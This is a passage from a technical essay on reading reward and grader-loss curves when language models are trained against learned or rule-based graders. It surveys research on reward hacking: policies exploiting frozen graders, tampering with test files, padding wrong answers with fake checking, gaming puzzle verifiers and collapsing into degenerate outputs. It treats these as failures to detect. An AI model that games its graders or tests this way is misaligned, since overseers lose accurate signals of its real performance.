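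The scale of the reward can also shift whenever the grader updates. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller one to grade them. Like Hong and colleagues, they trained the grader on pairs of solutions to score the right one above the wrong one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 1 to every raw score leaves it unchanged. But Hong and colleagues convert the raw score into a reward with the logistic function, and the same shift turns a reward of 0.50 into 0.73. Kirchner and colleagues penalised large scores to keep them near zero, and subtracted the batch average before computing rewards. The average of the adjusted scores is then zero at every step, however good the solutions are.

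A frozen grader's scale can still shift. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a run that trained an image model to show people wearing chosen clothes, with the same judge model checking every image against a checklist. The judge marked 11% of checklist items as failed in the first five steps, 3% around step 40 and 19% by the end. The paper attributes these changes to the judge giving different verdicts on images of similar quality.

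Rewards from different formulas are not comparable. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three ways of rewarding models that answer questions by searching. One formula rewarded only an exact match with the reference answer, another rewarded partial overlap, and the third also gave a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. With one random seed, the third formula gave the highest peak reward (0.358, against 0.314 for overlap and 0.216 for exact match) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training (20.5%, against 21.9% and 21.6%). The three rates are nearly equal, so most of the difference in reward came from the formulas.

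### Where the analogy breaks

In a minimax GAN, whatever the generator gains, the discriminator loses, but a correctness grader and its policy can both do well. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), one model solves problems and judges its own solutions. A rule checks each solution against a reference answer, and the model earns a reward as judge when its verdict agrees with the rule. If it solved every problem and approved every solution, it would earn full reward in both roles.

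Kirchner and colleagues restored some of the conflict by giving their policy two roles. In the helpful role, the policy earns reward for correct solutions that convince the grader, and in the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the grader. They proved that, if the policy can represent any function, in an equilibrium where the grader moves first and the policy responds, the helpful solutions are all correct, the grader accepts them, and no incorrect solution convinces it. They noted that language models do not meet the assumptions exactly.

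This changes the target value of the loss. An imitation grader should end up guessing, like a GAN's discriminator, but a correctness grader should end up with a low loss. The duality gap also changes, because there is no single game value that one player raises and the other lowers. An engineer has to measure separately how much the grader and the policy could each gain by responding better to the other.

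The policy also learns differently from a generator. A generator follows the discriminator's gradient at each sample. A policy that writes text can't do this, because text consists of discrete tokens, often from a vocabulary of more than 50,000 (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*), and no gradient can flow back through the choice of a token. In the common methods, the policy instead samples a group of outputs and moves towards those with a positive *advantage*, meaning a score above the group's average.

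A perfect grader is therefore less of an obstacle to training than a perfect discriminator. If it gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, the policy gets a clear signal from any group of answers that contains both. The signal disappears only when a group is all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that the policy's loss on such a step is exactly zero even though the model has not converged.

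A grader that has learned almost nothing can do more damage than a discriminator stuck at 1/2, which gives the generator no gradient. Hong and colleagues divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose their grader gives eight answers 0.50 and eight others 0.51. After that division, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1, so noise in the scores changes the policy as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

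Most measures from the GAN literature also need a reference set of good examples. Mathematics datasets include answers but often lack good solutions, and open-ended tasks may have neither. Demonstrations can also be flawed. In one task that Damani and colleagues used, a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating by tampering with the test file, so a policy that matched them perfectly would cheat a tenth of the time.

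Finally, searching for a best response takes far more compute for a policy trained against a learned grader than for a GAN. Grnarova and colleagues' duality-gap estimates on CIFAR-10 took 27 seconds each. Hong and colleagues trained their policy on 10,000 problems for 10 epochs with 16 answers per problem, or 1.6 million answers in total. Finding a strong new policy against one saved grader could take a run of similar size, in which case a curve of 20 such estimates would take 20 runs.

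### Reading the reward curve

The reward can rise because the policy has improved, because the policy has found outputs that the grader overrates, or because the grader has started giving higher scores to the same outputs. To test for the last of these, an engineer can save a set of outputs early in the run and score it again with each new grader. If the reward on these outputs also rises, the grader has changed. Distinguishing real improvement from outputs that the grader overrates takes an independent check. When Hong and colleagues kept their grader frozen, for example, the reward climbed to nearly 1 while accuracy on held-out problems fell. *What Broke & Why* calls a separately computed held-out accuracy the only defence.

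A flat reward is as ambiguous as a flat discriminator loss, because the policy and the grader may both be improving, or neither may be. Scoring the policy's new outputs with the grader saved at the start of the plateau helps to separate these cases, since an improved policy should score higher with the old grader. If it does not, the next check is the share of groups in which all scores are nearly equal. If that share is high, the policy is getting almost no signal.

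The reward formula can also flatten the reward curve. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clips each token's reward to a fixed range so that extreme scores don't destabilise training. Once most tokens reach the upper limit, the mean can hardly rise further, and you would need to log the unclipped scores to see whether they are still changing. Even without clipping, a short plateau is weak evidence of convergence. In the runs behind *What Broke & Why*, the reward and the loss trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps.

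### Reading the grader's loss

For a grader trained with cross-entropy on right and wrong answers, the loss from guessing depends on the share of answers that are right. If half are right, a grader that gives every answer a 0.5 probability of being right has a mean loss of 0.693. If only 5% are right, a grader that gives every answer 0.05 has a mean loss of 0.199. The loss can therefore fall by more than two thirds because the policy has got worse, even though the grader still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The engineer should compare the loss with the guessing value for the current share of right answers, not with a fixed 0.693.

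When an imitation grader's loss is near chance, the policy's outputs may have become indistinguishable from human ones, or the grader may have stopped discriminating. Likewise, when a correctness grader is near chance, the policy's mistakes may have become subtle, or the grader may have collapsed. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a collapse in a model trained both to write code and to compare pairs of its own solutions. The model's grading reward is higher the closer its score $v$, between 0 and 1, is to the true label. In the simplest form, the reward is $v$ for a right solution and $1-v$ for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell whether a solution is right expects 0.5 from any score it gives, so it has no incentive to move away from a score of 0.5. The model settled there, which the paper calls "Safe Bet Collapse". To prevent this, Singh and colleagues gave no reward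 unless the score was within 0.2 of the true label. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a score of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average when the model is guessing.

Testing a correctness grader on a fixed set of labelled examples it never trains on can show whether it has collapsed or is just facing harder outputs. A collapsed grader fails on these examples too, while a grader facing harder outputs still gets them right. Hong and colleagues tracked their grader this way on a benchmark of mathematical answers. For an imitation grader, the corresponding check is to train a new grader on the same outputs and see whether it does better than guessing.

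A correctness grader's loss may be near zero only because the outputs have become easy to grade. Singh and colleagues found that when they trained the grading role on pairs of two wrong solutions, the policy could collapse into writing empty or trivially wrong code, which it could easily reject to earn the grading reward. They called this the "Empty Solution Loop". A GAN generator gains nothing by making the discriminator's job easier, but here a single set of weights received the rewards for both writing and grading. The researchers stopped the loop by training the grading role only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

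A grader can also get a low loss by giving nearly every answer the same verdict. In *RL Tango* (2025), most of the policy's answers are wrong early in training, so most of the grader's labels are negative and the grader can collapse. *RL Tango* counters this by giving the rarer class more weight. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) saw a baseline's grader end up rejecting almost everything, right or wrong. They noticed because they measured recall separately for each class, as the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, because a grader that rejects everything is 95% accurate when 95% of the answers are wrong.

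A grader's loss can also be low because of the examples it is measured on. *Learning Reasoning Rewards* trains the grader on old outputs from a replay buffer, which makes the reward steadier. The loss then partly reflects how well the grader handles outputs that the policy no longer produces. Hong and colleagues use an assistant model to write the wrong answers, and these may be easier to recognise than the policy's own mistakes. A grader can also separate its two classes well while giving high scores to outputs that belong to neither. *Limitation Learning* (2025) trained a dialogue model against an imitation grader and took the loss and accuracy curves as evidence of steady improvement. When the grader then scored random token sequences, it gave a high reward to a few nonsensical ones.

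Kirchner and colleagues used a measurement that removes the effect of the proportion of right and wrong solutions. For each problem, they took equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the policy and checked whether the highest-scoring one was right. A grader that guesses succeeds half the time, whatever the policy's accuracy.

When both curves oscillate, the two models may be circling like the players in the Dirac-GAN, with each round of improvement undone by the next. They may also be improving under a training schedule that makes the curves jump. Kirchner and colleagues reset both models to their initial weights in every round, so their curves restart at each boundary even when results improve from round to round. Comparing the models at the end of successive rounds on an independent check distinguishes the two cases.

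Sometimes an oscillation comes from a surface feature of the outputs. Damani and colleagues gave one imitation grader the full text of stories, and it relied heavily on their length, so the policy's stories swung between long and short. Plotting output length beside the reward would reveal this pattern. To remedy it, they gave the grader short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. For a system that generates chords alongside a live musician, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) attributes unstable training to the changing reward and begins training with 200 steps in which the grader updates only once for every five policy updates. If an oscillation shrinks when the update ratio changes, a mismatch in learning speed is a likely cause.

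### An invented example of two runs with the same curves

Suppose two runs, A and B, each train a policy against the kind of grader Hong and colleagues used. The grader is trained on pairs of a right answer and an assistant model's wrong version of it. Both policies write right answers and plainly wrong ones. Run B's policy also writes wrong answers that end with a confident paragraph of fake checking. These never appear in the grader's training pairs, and the grader gives them the same score as right answers.

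| Step | Score for right and padded answers | Score for plainly wrong answers | Mean reward, both runs | Grader loss, both runs | Right answers, run A | Right answers, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.169 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 50% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.061 | 60% | 30% |

In run B, 15% of answers are padded at step 1,000 and 30% at step 2,000, so the share of highly scored answers and the mean reward are the same in both runs. The grader's loss is also the same because it depends only on the scores of right and plainly wrong answers. An engineer who sees the reward and loss curves would report steady progress in both runs, but run B has lost a quarter of its accuracy.

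### The GAN measures as tests

The equivalent of the minimax loss is a test that trains a new grader against the frozen policy. An engineer collects the policy's outputs, gets labels for them (or human outputs for comparison), trains the new grader on one part of the data and tests it on another. For an imitation grader, the policy passes if the new grader does no better than guessing on the test data. For a correctness grader, the current grader passes if the new one finds no errors that the current one missed. In the invented example, a new grader trained on run B's answers would learn to give padded answers 0.20. Run B's mean score at step 2,000 would fall from 0.56 to 0.38, while run A's would not change.

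The new grader can easily be too weak. If the policy uses a trick in 1% of its outputs and the engineer labels 200 outputs, the grader will have about two examples of the trick to train on and will probably miss it. It may also miss the same tricks as the old grader if both start from the same pretrained model, and starting from the old grader's weights makes this more likely. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) is a partial precedent because it restarts the grader from its base weights in every round and gives the grader and the policy separate halves of the problems. The test requires one supervised training run plus the labels. Hong and colleagues trained their original grader, a small model, on 58,700 labelled answers for three epochs. Where no automatic checker exists, the labels probably cost more than the computing.

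The other half of the duality gap corresponds to training a fresh policy against the frozen grader. *Odds Law* (2026) defines the relevant quantity as the highest acceptance rate that any producer of wrong answers could reach, and a successful attack gives a lower bound on it. Kirchner and colleagues trained new policies to attack the grader in three ways, two with variants of the sneaky reward and one with only the grader's score as the reward. A sneaky attack counted as a success when 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful policy's correct ones. The score-only attack counted as a success when the policy's accuracy fell below 20%.

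They recorded the number of training steps each attack needed, which is more informative than a pass or fail. After the first round, no attack beat a grader a hundredth of the policy's size within 8,000 steps, while graders a thousandth of its size remained exploitable for longer. A pass means only that this search failed within its step limit, and they described their attacks as "far from complete". An attack may also fail because it never finds a first high-scoring wrong answer to learn from, like the chess exploiter that never won a game. This test takes the most compute because each saved grader needs a new reinforcement-learning run, so it makes sense to try nonsense inputs first and run this test on only a few checkpoints.

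A test that takes less compute is to score saved policies with saved graders, similar to the search over snapshots that Grnarova and colleagues tried for GANs. In the invented grid below, the logged reward is the diagonal, which stays at 0.50.

| | Grader from step 0 | Grader from step 1,000 | Grader from step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from step 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Policy from step 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
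| Policy from step 2,000 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Scores rise from top to bottom in every column, so all three graders rate the later policies higher. If the policy and grader were circling, a later policy would score lower than an earlier one in some columns. Scores from a grader trained on pairs have no fixed zero, so they can only be compared within a column.

A pass shows that the policy has not been replacing one weakness with another that an earlier or later grader would detect. It does not rule out a weakness that all the saved graders share. Runs A and B would produce identical grids, since every grader scores padded answers the same as right ones. Using only graders from one short stretch of training weakens the test in the same way. With ten saved policies, ten graders and 500 prompts, the test takes 5,000 new outputs and 50,000 scores, and requires no training.

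Held-out correctness and human judgment serve the same purpose here as FID does for images. A gain on one of these independent checks shows that the outputs have improved in the respect it measures, and it would distinguish runs A and B. A check can be too weak because it is small. With 500 problems, one answer to each and an accuracy near 58%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a gain of two points could be chance. A check can also be too similar to the grader. Damani and colleagues used one language model as the judge in training and a stronger one, with a different prompt, for the main evaluation of their stories. *When Rubrics Fail* repeated its comparison of methods with a judge from another model family, and the ranking stayed the same.

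People can be weak checkers too. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution, and the contractors became less accurate at judging a policy trained only for correctness, whose solutions had become hard to follow. An independent check requires a fixed set of labelled problems or time from human judges. Like FID, it stops being independent once engineers train on it, and it becomes somewhat less independent when they use it to choose many settings.

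A policy can pass all of these tests on average while producing less and less varied outputs, so a coverage measure is also useful. For stories, Damani and colleagues had a language model label 200 samples for 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. For each feature, they computed the entropy, which is higher when the stories spread over more values, and the total variation distance from human stories, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each value's share. In the run without an imitation grader, more than half the stories had an ominous tone, against 10% of the human ones, which alone puts the distance for tone above 0.4.

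For tasks with checkable answers, Singh and colleagues report *Pass@N*, the probability that at least one of $N$ attempts is right. If a policy's accuracy on single attempts rises while its Pass@16 falls, it is losing solutions that it used to find occasionally. A coverage measure misses narrowing if it omits the feature that has narrowed, or if the sample is too small to contain rare kinds of output. Labelling 200 stories for 15 features takes only 3,000 automatic labels. Low variety is not always a fault. When a mathematics question has a single right answer, the measure should look at the methods of solution.

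### When the curves deserve trust

The strongest case for reading the logged curves applies to a correctness grader trained on true labels for the policy's own outputs. Suppose the reward is the grader's probability $v$ that an answer is right, and let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The grader's loss on an answer is $-\ln v$ if it is right and $-\ln(1-v)$ if it is wrong. Since $1-u \le -\ln u$ for any $u$ between 0 and 1, the error $|v-y|$ is never larger than the loss. Averaging over the policy's answers gives

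$$|\text{mean reward} - \text{accuracy}| \;\le\; \text{grader loss}.$$

With a mean reward of 0.56 and a grader loss of 0.06, the policy's accuracy must be between 50% and 62%. A low loss here proves that the mean reward is close to the policy's accuracy, unlike in a GAN, where a low discriminator loss proves that the generator is far from the data.

The bound holds only if the engineer computes the loss on fresh outputs of the current policy, before the grader trains on them, and with correct labels. In the invented example, run B ended with a reward of 0.56, a loss of 0.061 and an accuracy of 30%. These figures violate the bound because the loss was computed on pairs that contained no padded answers. Cross-entropy on the policy's own labelled answers would have been 0.22 in run A and 0.64 in run B, so the two runs would have looked different in the log.

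Damani and colleagues' reward has a simpler guarantee. An output that fails the automatic check scores 0 and no output scores above 1, so the mean reward cannot exceed the pass rate. A mean reward of 0.4 therefore proves that at least 40% of the outputs passed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, has a weaker guarantee because only part of its reward comes from a rule-based verifier and the rest comes from a judge model. The total can still rise through the judge's part alone, so the two parts should be plotted separately.

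These guarantees depend on how accurate the labels are. Hong and colleagues tested a common rule-based checker of mathematical answers. Of the answers it accepted, 96% were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right answers because it could not parse the rest. A policy that gets half its problems right could raise its measured accuracy from about a third to about a half just by writing answers in a format the checker can parse. Labels are even less reliable when the policy can influence them. When Pan and colleagues ran an earlier method that takes the policy's most common answer as the label, the policy's answers became more alike and the rewards became less accurate.

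A check can also be correct but incomplete. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required finding a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The models learned to list the answer for each train instead, and the verifier accepted the lists. A stricter verifier eliminated the shortcut in controlled training runs. The reward and accuracy were both correct by the first verifier's definition, and scoring held-out problems with that verifier need not have exposed the shortcut. *Odds Law* names proof checkers and type systems as verifiers that stay reliable however the policy trains, because their rules bound how often they accept a wrong answer, whereas learned graders often have no such bound.

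## Co-training runs that logged an independent check

Runs A and B in the invented example had the same reward and loss curves but very different accuracies. Real runs can show whether this happens in practice only if researchers recorded an independent check during training as well as at the end. Most such runs come from simulated robotics, arithmetic and programming, where a program can check whether the policy succeeded.

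### Imitating an expert in a simulator

Adversarial imitation learning is the form of reinforcement learning closest to a GAN. A policy controls a simulated robot, for example, while a discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from an expert's. The policy's reward comes only from the discriminator, not from the task. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method to avoid the slower route of inferring the expert's reward and then training a policy on it. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes the game as a GAN's with the labels reversed, so $D$ is the probability that a state came from the policy. At equilibrium $D$ is still 1/2 everywhere.

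The simulator also computes the true return, so researchers can check the policy against it without training on it. Ho and Ermon reported significant gains over earlier model-free methods in imitating complex behaviours. These gains show that the final policies were good, but not whether an engineer could have tracked their improvement by watching the discriminator.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, compared discriminator accuracy with task success for a robot arm that has to put an object on a plate. The student, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements, starts with a success rate of 26.2%. The teacher, a stronger model with the same architecture, succeeds in 93.8% of trials. Zhu and Wang recorded 12,800 samples of the teacher's joint positions once. In the main runs, the student's reward came only from a discriminator that compared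 its behaviour with the teacher's. The simulator judged task success, which served as the independent check.

| Discriminator | Its accuracy | Policy's learning rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees positions and actions, 100 updates per step | Nearly 0.998 | At most $10^{-5}$ | 25.4% |
| As above but weaker, 8 updates per step | 0.7–0.8 | At most $10^{-5}$ | About 26% |
| Sees joint positions only, trains on recent batches too | About 0.78 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 26.2% |
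| Same settings as the previous row | Not given | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 68.8% |

The high discriminator accuracy in the first row correctly indicated that the student behaved unlike the teacher. The accuracy in the second row is closer to chance because Zhu and Wang weakened the discriminator, not because the student behaved more like the teacher. With 256 trials, the standard error of a success rate near 26% is about 2.7 percentage points, so none of the first three students differs measurably from the starting one.

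The last row shows that the policy's learning rate had been holding the student back. A separate method, in which the teacher scores every action directly, also reached only 28.1% at the lowest learning rate. An engineer who tried to fix the first three runs by adjusting the discriminator until its accuracy looked balanced would have been changing the wrong network. But the table doesn't give the discriminator's accuracy for the successful run, so we can't tell whether it fell as the student improved.

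Zhu and Wang changed the reward formula between configurations, along with several other settings. The first discriminator's reward was $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is now the probability that the behaviour came from the teacher. This reward is 0.693 when student and teacher match. The third discriminator's reward was $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which is 0 when they match. With the best discriminator, its mean over the student's behaviour is $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with $q$ for the student and $p$ for the teacher, so the ideal curve climbs from below zero and stops at zero. The first formula is always positive, which adds a bias in tasks where episodes vary in length, because a policy can get more reward just by making the episode last longer.

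They also softened the discriminator's labels to 0.9 and 0.1. A perfect discriminator then has a loss of 0.65 instead of 0, while one that outputs 0.5 for every sample still has a loss of 1.386. A loss of 0.7 is therefore close to the minimum and does not indicate an even contest between the discriminator and the generator.

One control run replaced the discriminator's reward with random noise, and success during training still peaked at 42%, above the student's starting rate. Zhu and Wang concluded that a temporary peak isn't enough evidence of imitation. The 42% is not directly comparable with the 26.2%, because they measured the peak on actions sampled from the policy and the 26.2% by always taking its most probable action.

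The success measure mattered again when they continued the 68.8% run with four passes over each batch instead of one. Between steps 150 and 300, smoothed success during training ranged from about 60% to 70% with either setting. In separate tests that used the most probable actions, the four-pass student reached 76.6%, against 66.4% for the one-pass student at step 280. Anyone looking only at success during training would have missed most of this gain. But the 76.6% includes any trial in which the object was on the plate at some point. In one recorded trial of an earlier checkpoint, the robot placed the object correctly and then picked it up again. Counting only trials that ended in success gives 58.6%.

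This evidence covers one task and one student, without repeated training seeds.

### A prover and a verifier

Prover-verifier training explicitly rewards the policy for misleading the grader. Kirchner and colleagues trained their policy in the helpful and sneaky roles described earlier. They plotted the grader's scores for right and wrong solutions separately, along with the policy's accuracy in each role.

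Within every round, the scores rose steadily in both roles, but accuracy did not. The helpful role mostly improved, then lost some accuracy towards the end of each round while its scores were still rising. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may be because a single model plays both roles and the sneaky role was learning to be wrong. A plot of the mean score alone would have shown the same smooth rise before and after the helpful role began to lose accuracy.

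More encouragingly, the helpful role's accuracy increased from round to round, and human contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct far more often. A policy trained only for correctness was more accurate than the helpful role, however. The contractors' judgments are a more independent check than the accuracy figures, because correctness was also part of the helpful role's reward, although accuracy was measured on separate test problems.

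The gains depended on the grader's size. A grader with a ten-thousandth of the policy's computing power made training unstable and produced weak policies. A grader with the same computing power as the policy did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the policy trained against it ended up producing accurate but hard-to-follow output. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

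Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave the grader's score to solutions that matched their role and a fixed penalty to those that did not. The sneaky role should need more training steps to fool the grader each round, but with this reward it needed fewer from round 1 to round 3. They suspected that the two roles had quickly adopted different styles, so the grader could separate right solutions from wrong ones by style without learning to check the mathematics. If so, the grader's loss could have been low throughout while it learned little about correctness.

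*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* removes the conflict between being right and being easy to check. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model learns to rewrite the solution so that the grader can verify it. The paper reports stable training and easier-to-follow solutions, with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy is a narrow check here because it mostly tests whether the rewriting preserves the solver's answer. The paper leaves human evaluation of legibility to future work.

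### One grader frozen, one updated

In *Cooper*, Hong and colleagues trained the same language model three times, once each with rewards from a frozen grader, a co-trained grader and a rule-based checker. They plotted the training reward alongside accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems. The model scored 54.63% on these problems before training.

| Source of reward | Mean reward late in training | Final accuracy on MATH500 |
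|---|---|---|
| Frozen grader | Nearly 1 | 29.70% |
| Co-trained grader | About 0.5 | 58.05% |
| Rule-based checker | Not comparable | 57.55% |

Choosing between the two learned graders by reward would have meant keeping the worse policy. The frozen run's accuracy reached 58% by about step 120, roughly the co-trained run's final accuracy, then fell below 52% as the reward jumped. An engineer tracking held-out accuracy could have stopped at step 120 and kept a good model.

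The reward also did not track accuracy in the successful run, where it stayed near 0.5 while accuracy rose. Hong and colleagues describe this as a realistic reward level. But the grader's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward of 0.5 does not imply that the policy is right about half the time.

Hong and colleagues also tracked the co-trained grader's accuracy on a benchmark of labelled answers. It stayed around 89.7% throughout, with fluctuations below half a point, which they took as evidence that the updates had not destabilised the grader. But the frozen grader's weights never changed, so its accuracy must have stayed at its initial 89.42% even while the policy learned to exploit it. The benchmark did not contain the kind of answer the policy had learned to produce, so a constant score can rule out a collapsed grader but not an exploited one.

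The damage from the frozen grader is too large to be chance, and it also appeared with a second language model, whose average over five benchmarks fell from 38.50% to 24.80%. The table lists an average of 38.91% for the first model, but its five scores average only 29.17%, so the collapse was worse than the listed figure suggests. Co-training's advantage over the rule-based checker is much less certain, averaging 0.54 percentage points for the first model and 0.50 for the second. On MATH500, with eight answers to each of 500 problems, chance could produce a difference of half a point.

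### Discriminators that reward language models

Several recent systems use a discriminator to reward a language model, as adversarial imitation does for robots. In one, the black-box distillation method of Ye and colleagues (2025), a student learns to imitate a proprietary model without access to its probabilities, and a discriminator learns to tell the two models' texts apart. According to Zhu and Wang, the student and discriminator both go through a warm-up phase first, so the student already resembles the teacher when the adversarial phase begins.

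RARO, by Cai and Provilkov (2025), uses demonstrations to train a single model as both a reasoning policy and its critic. Damani and colleagues credit it with strong performance without a task-specific verifier. They also point out that its discriminator replaces the verifier entirely, so nothing in the reward depends directly on correctness. A strong final score shows that imitating good examples can teach a model to reason, but it doesn't show whether the reward followed correctness during training.

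Damani and colleagues tested their system, which combines a verifier with a discriminator, on an arithmetic task in which the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the test file that will check it, so it can cheat by changing the tests. The proxy reward comes from running the solution against the returned tests, and the gold reward comes from running it against the original ones. Training uses only the proxy reward. The cheating rate is the gap between the two rewards.

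With the verifier's reward alone, the proxy reward rose but the gold reward did not rise with it. The cheating rate ended above 96% at all three strengths of a penalty meant to keep the policy close to its starting point. Adding the discriminator cut the cheating rate to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a policy trained directly on the gold reward. Training on the discriminator's score alone produced little cheating but hardly any gain in accuracy.

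In the successful run, cheating rose around step 30 and then quickly fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to recognise it as typical of the model. The formula for the best discriminator supports this. A tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. If half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, and the discriminator can see only whether an output cheats, the best discriminator gives cheating outputs a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$ and honest ones $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$.

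The same formula makes the end of the run harder to explain. With about 60% of outputs honestly correct and 1% cheating, cheating makes up only 1.6% of the passing outputs, far less than in the demonstrations. The best discriminator would give cheating outputs 0.86 and honest ones 0.48, which would push the policy back towards cheating a tenth of the time. The real discriminator may have relied on other differences between the model's cheating and the cheating in the demonstrations, the policy may have cheated too rarely to learn that cheating was rewarded more, or the run may have stopped too early. Training a new discriminator on the final policy's outputs would show whether the first explanation is right. For this comparison, Damani and colleagues plot reward and cheating but not the discriminator's loss.

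In a second task, fixing bugs in short programs, the independent check was the size of the edit, since people usually change as little as possible. Training on the combined reward raised the share of programs that passed their unit tests from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as human ones. With the verifier's reward alone, the policy reached a similar pass rate by rewriting the programs from scratch. With the discriminator's reward alone, the edits stayed small but the pass rate did not rise. A policy can therefore score well with an imitation grader by copying a style that is visible in every demonstration, without improving in correctness, which is harder to see.

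For stories, the independent check was the stronger judge model, which compared each generated story with a human one. Stories from the combined method won 22% of these comparisons, up from 2%. The policy trained on the weaker judge's verdicts alone won slightly more, so anyone choosing by win rate alone would have picked it. But its stories were mostly ominous, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

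Damani and colleagues name instability as a main difficulty, which they reduced "through engineering effort but did not eliminate".

### The policy's skill and the grader's skill

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* is a useful comparison, although all its rewards came from a rule-based checker. It trained models of three sizes either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right. It then measured how accurately each model judged solutions written by a different model.

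| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the smallest model to solve problems left its judgment almost unchanged, and the same training made the 3-billion-parameter model a worse judge. Models trained only to judge, however, solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the three sizes scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% when trained to judge, and 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% when trained to solve. The two skills can therefore improve together or separately, depending on which one the reward targets. If a single network is both policy and grader, an engineer who sees it solve more problems still has to measure its grading separately.

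*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* builds a check on the grader into the training loop. Its policy turns noise into text over several steps, and a critic predicts at an intermediate step whether the finished answer will pass the verifier. Every few iterations, the algorithm uses recent examples to compute the critic's AUC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure. If the AUC falls below a set floor, the algorithm gives the critic extra training. A critic that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the share of correct answers, whereas the baseline for a cross-entropy loss shifts with that share.

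On four reasoning tasks, the best version of this method improved accuracy by 4.7 to 14.2 percentage points over the starting model, while a version without a critic lost 0.2 points on one task and gained 3.2 to 3.9 on the others. These final accuracies are evidence that the critic was useful. AUC and accuracy would have to be measured over the same training steps to show whether an engineer could have used the critic's AUC to tell when the policy was improving.

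### A fixed verifier with known errors

When a grader and policy change together, either can cause a gap between reward and correctness. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They kept the verifier fixed, which ruled out changes in the grader as a cause. They also knew the correct answers, so they could count the wrong responses that the verifier accepted.

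Let $a$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $w$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the mean reward is $a$ and the share of correct responses is $a(1-w)$. Over time, correctness changes at the rate

$$(1-w)\,\dot a - a\,\dot w.$$

The first term is the gain from more acceptances, and the second is the loss from a larger share of them being wrong. Correctness falls whenever the second term is larger. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share rises from 50% to 70%, correctness drops from 30% to 24%.

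A single question with three possible answers shows why the mix can get worse even though the verifier rewards right and wrong accepted answers equally. One answer is correct, the second is wrong but accepted, and the third is rejected. Let the policy have a separate adjustable weight for each answer and follow the exact gradient of the reward. The log of the odds between the accepted wrong answer and the correct one then changes at the rate

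$$(1-a)\,(\pi_{\text{wrong}} - \pi_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the current probability of each answer. Whichever accepted answer is more common pulls ahead. The verifier has no preference between them, so the policy's starting point decides.

In real models the answers share parameters, which can favour wrong answers even when they start out less common. Moya and colleagues call this "correctness-to-hack leakage". An update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted wrong answers more likely than correct ones. In small simulated problems where 30% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, that share grew, and correctness first improved and then declined while the reward kept rising. With 10% wrong at the start, correctness and reward both kept improving, and with 50%, correctness declined throughout. The verifier and training method were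 the same, so a rising reward did not show whether correctness was improving.

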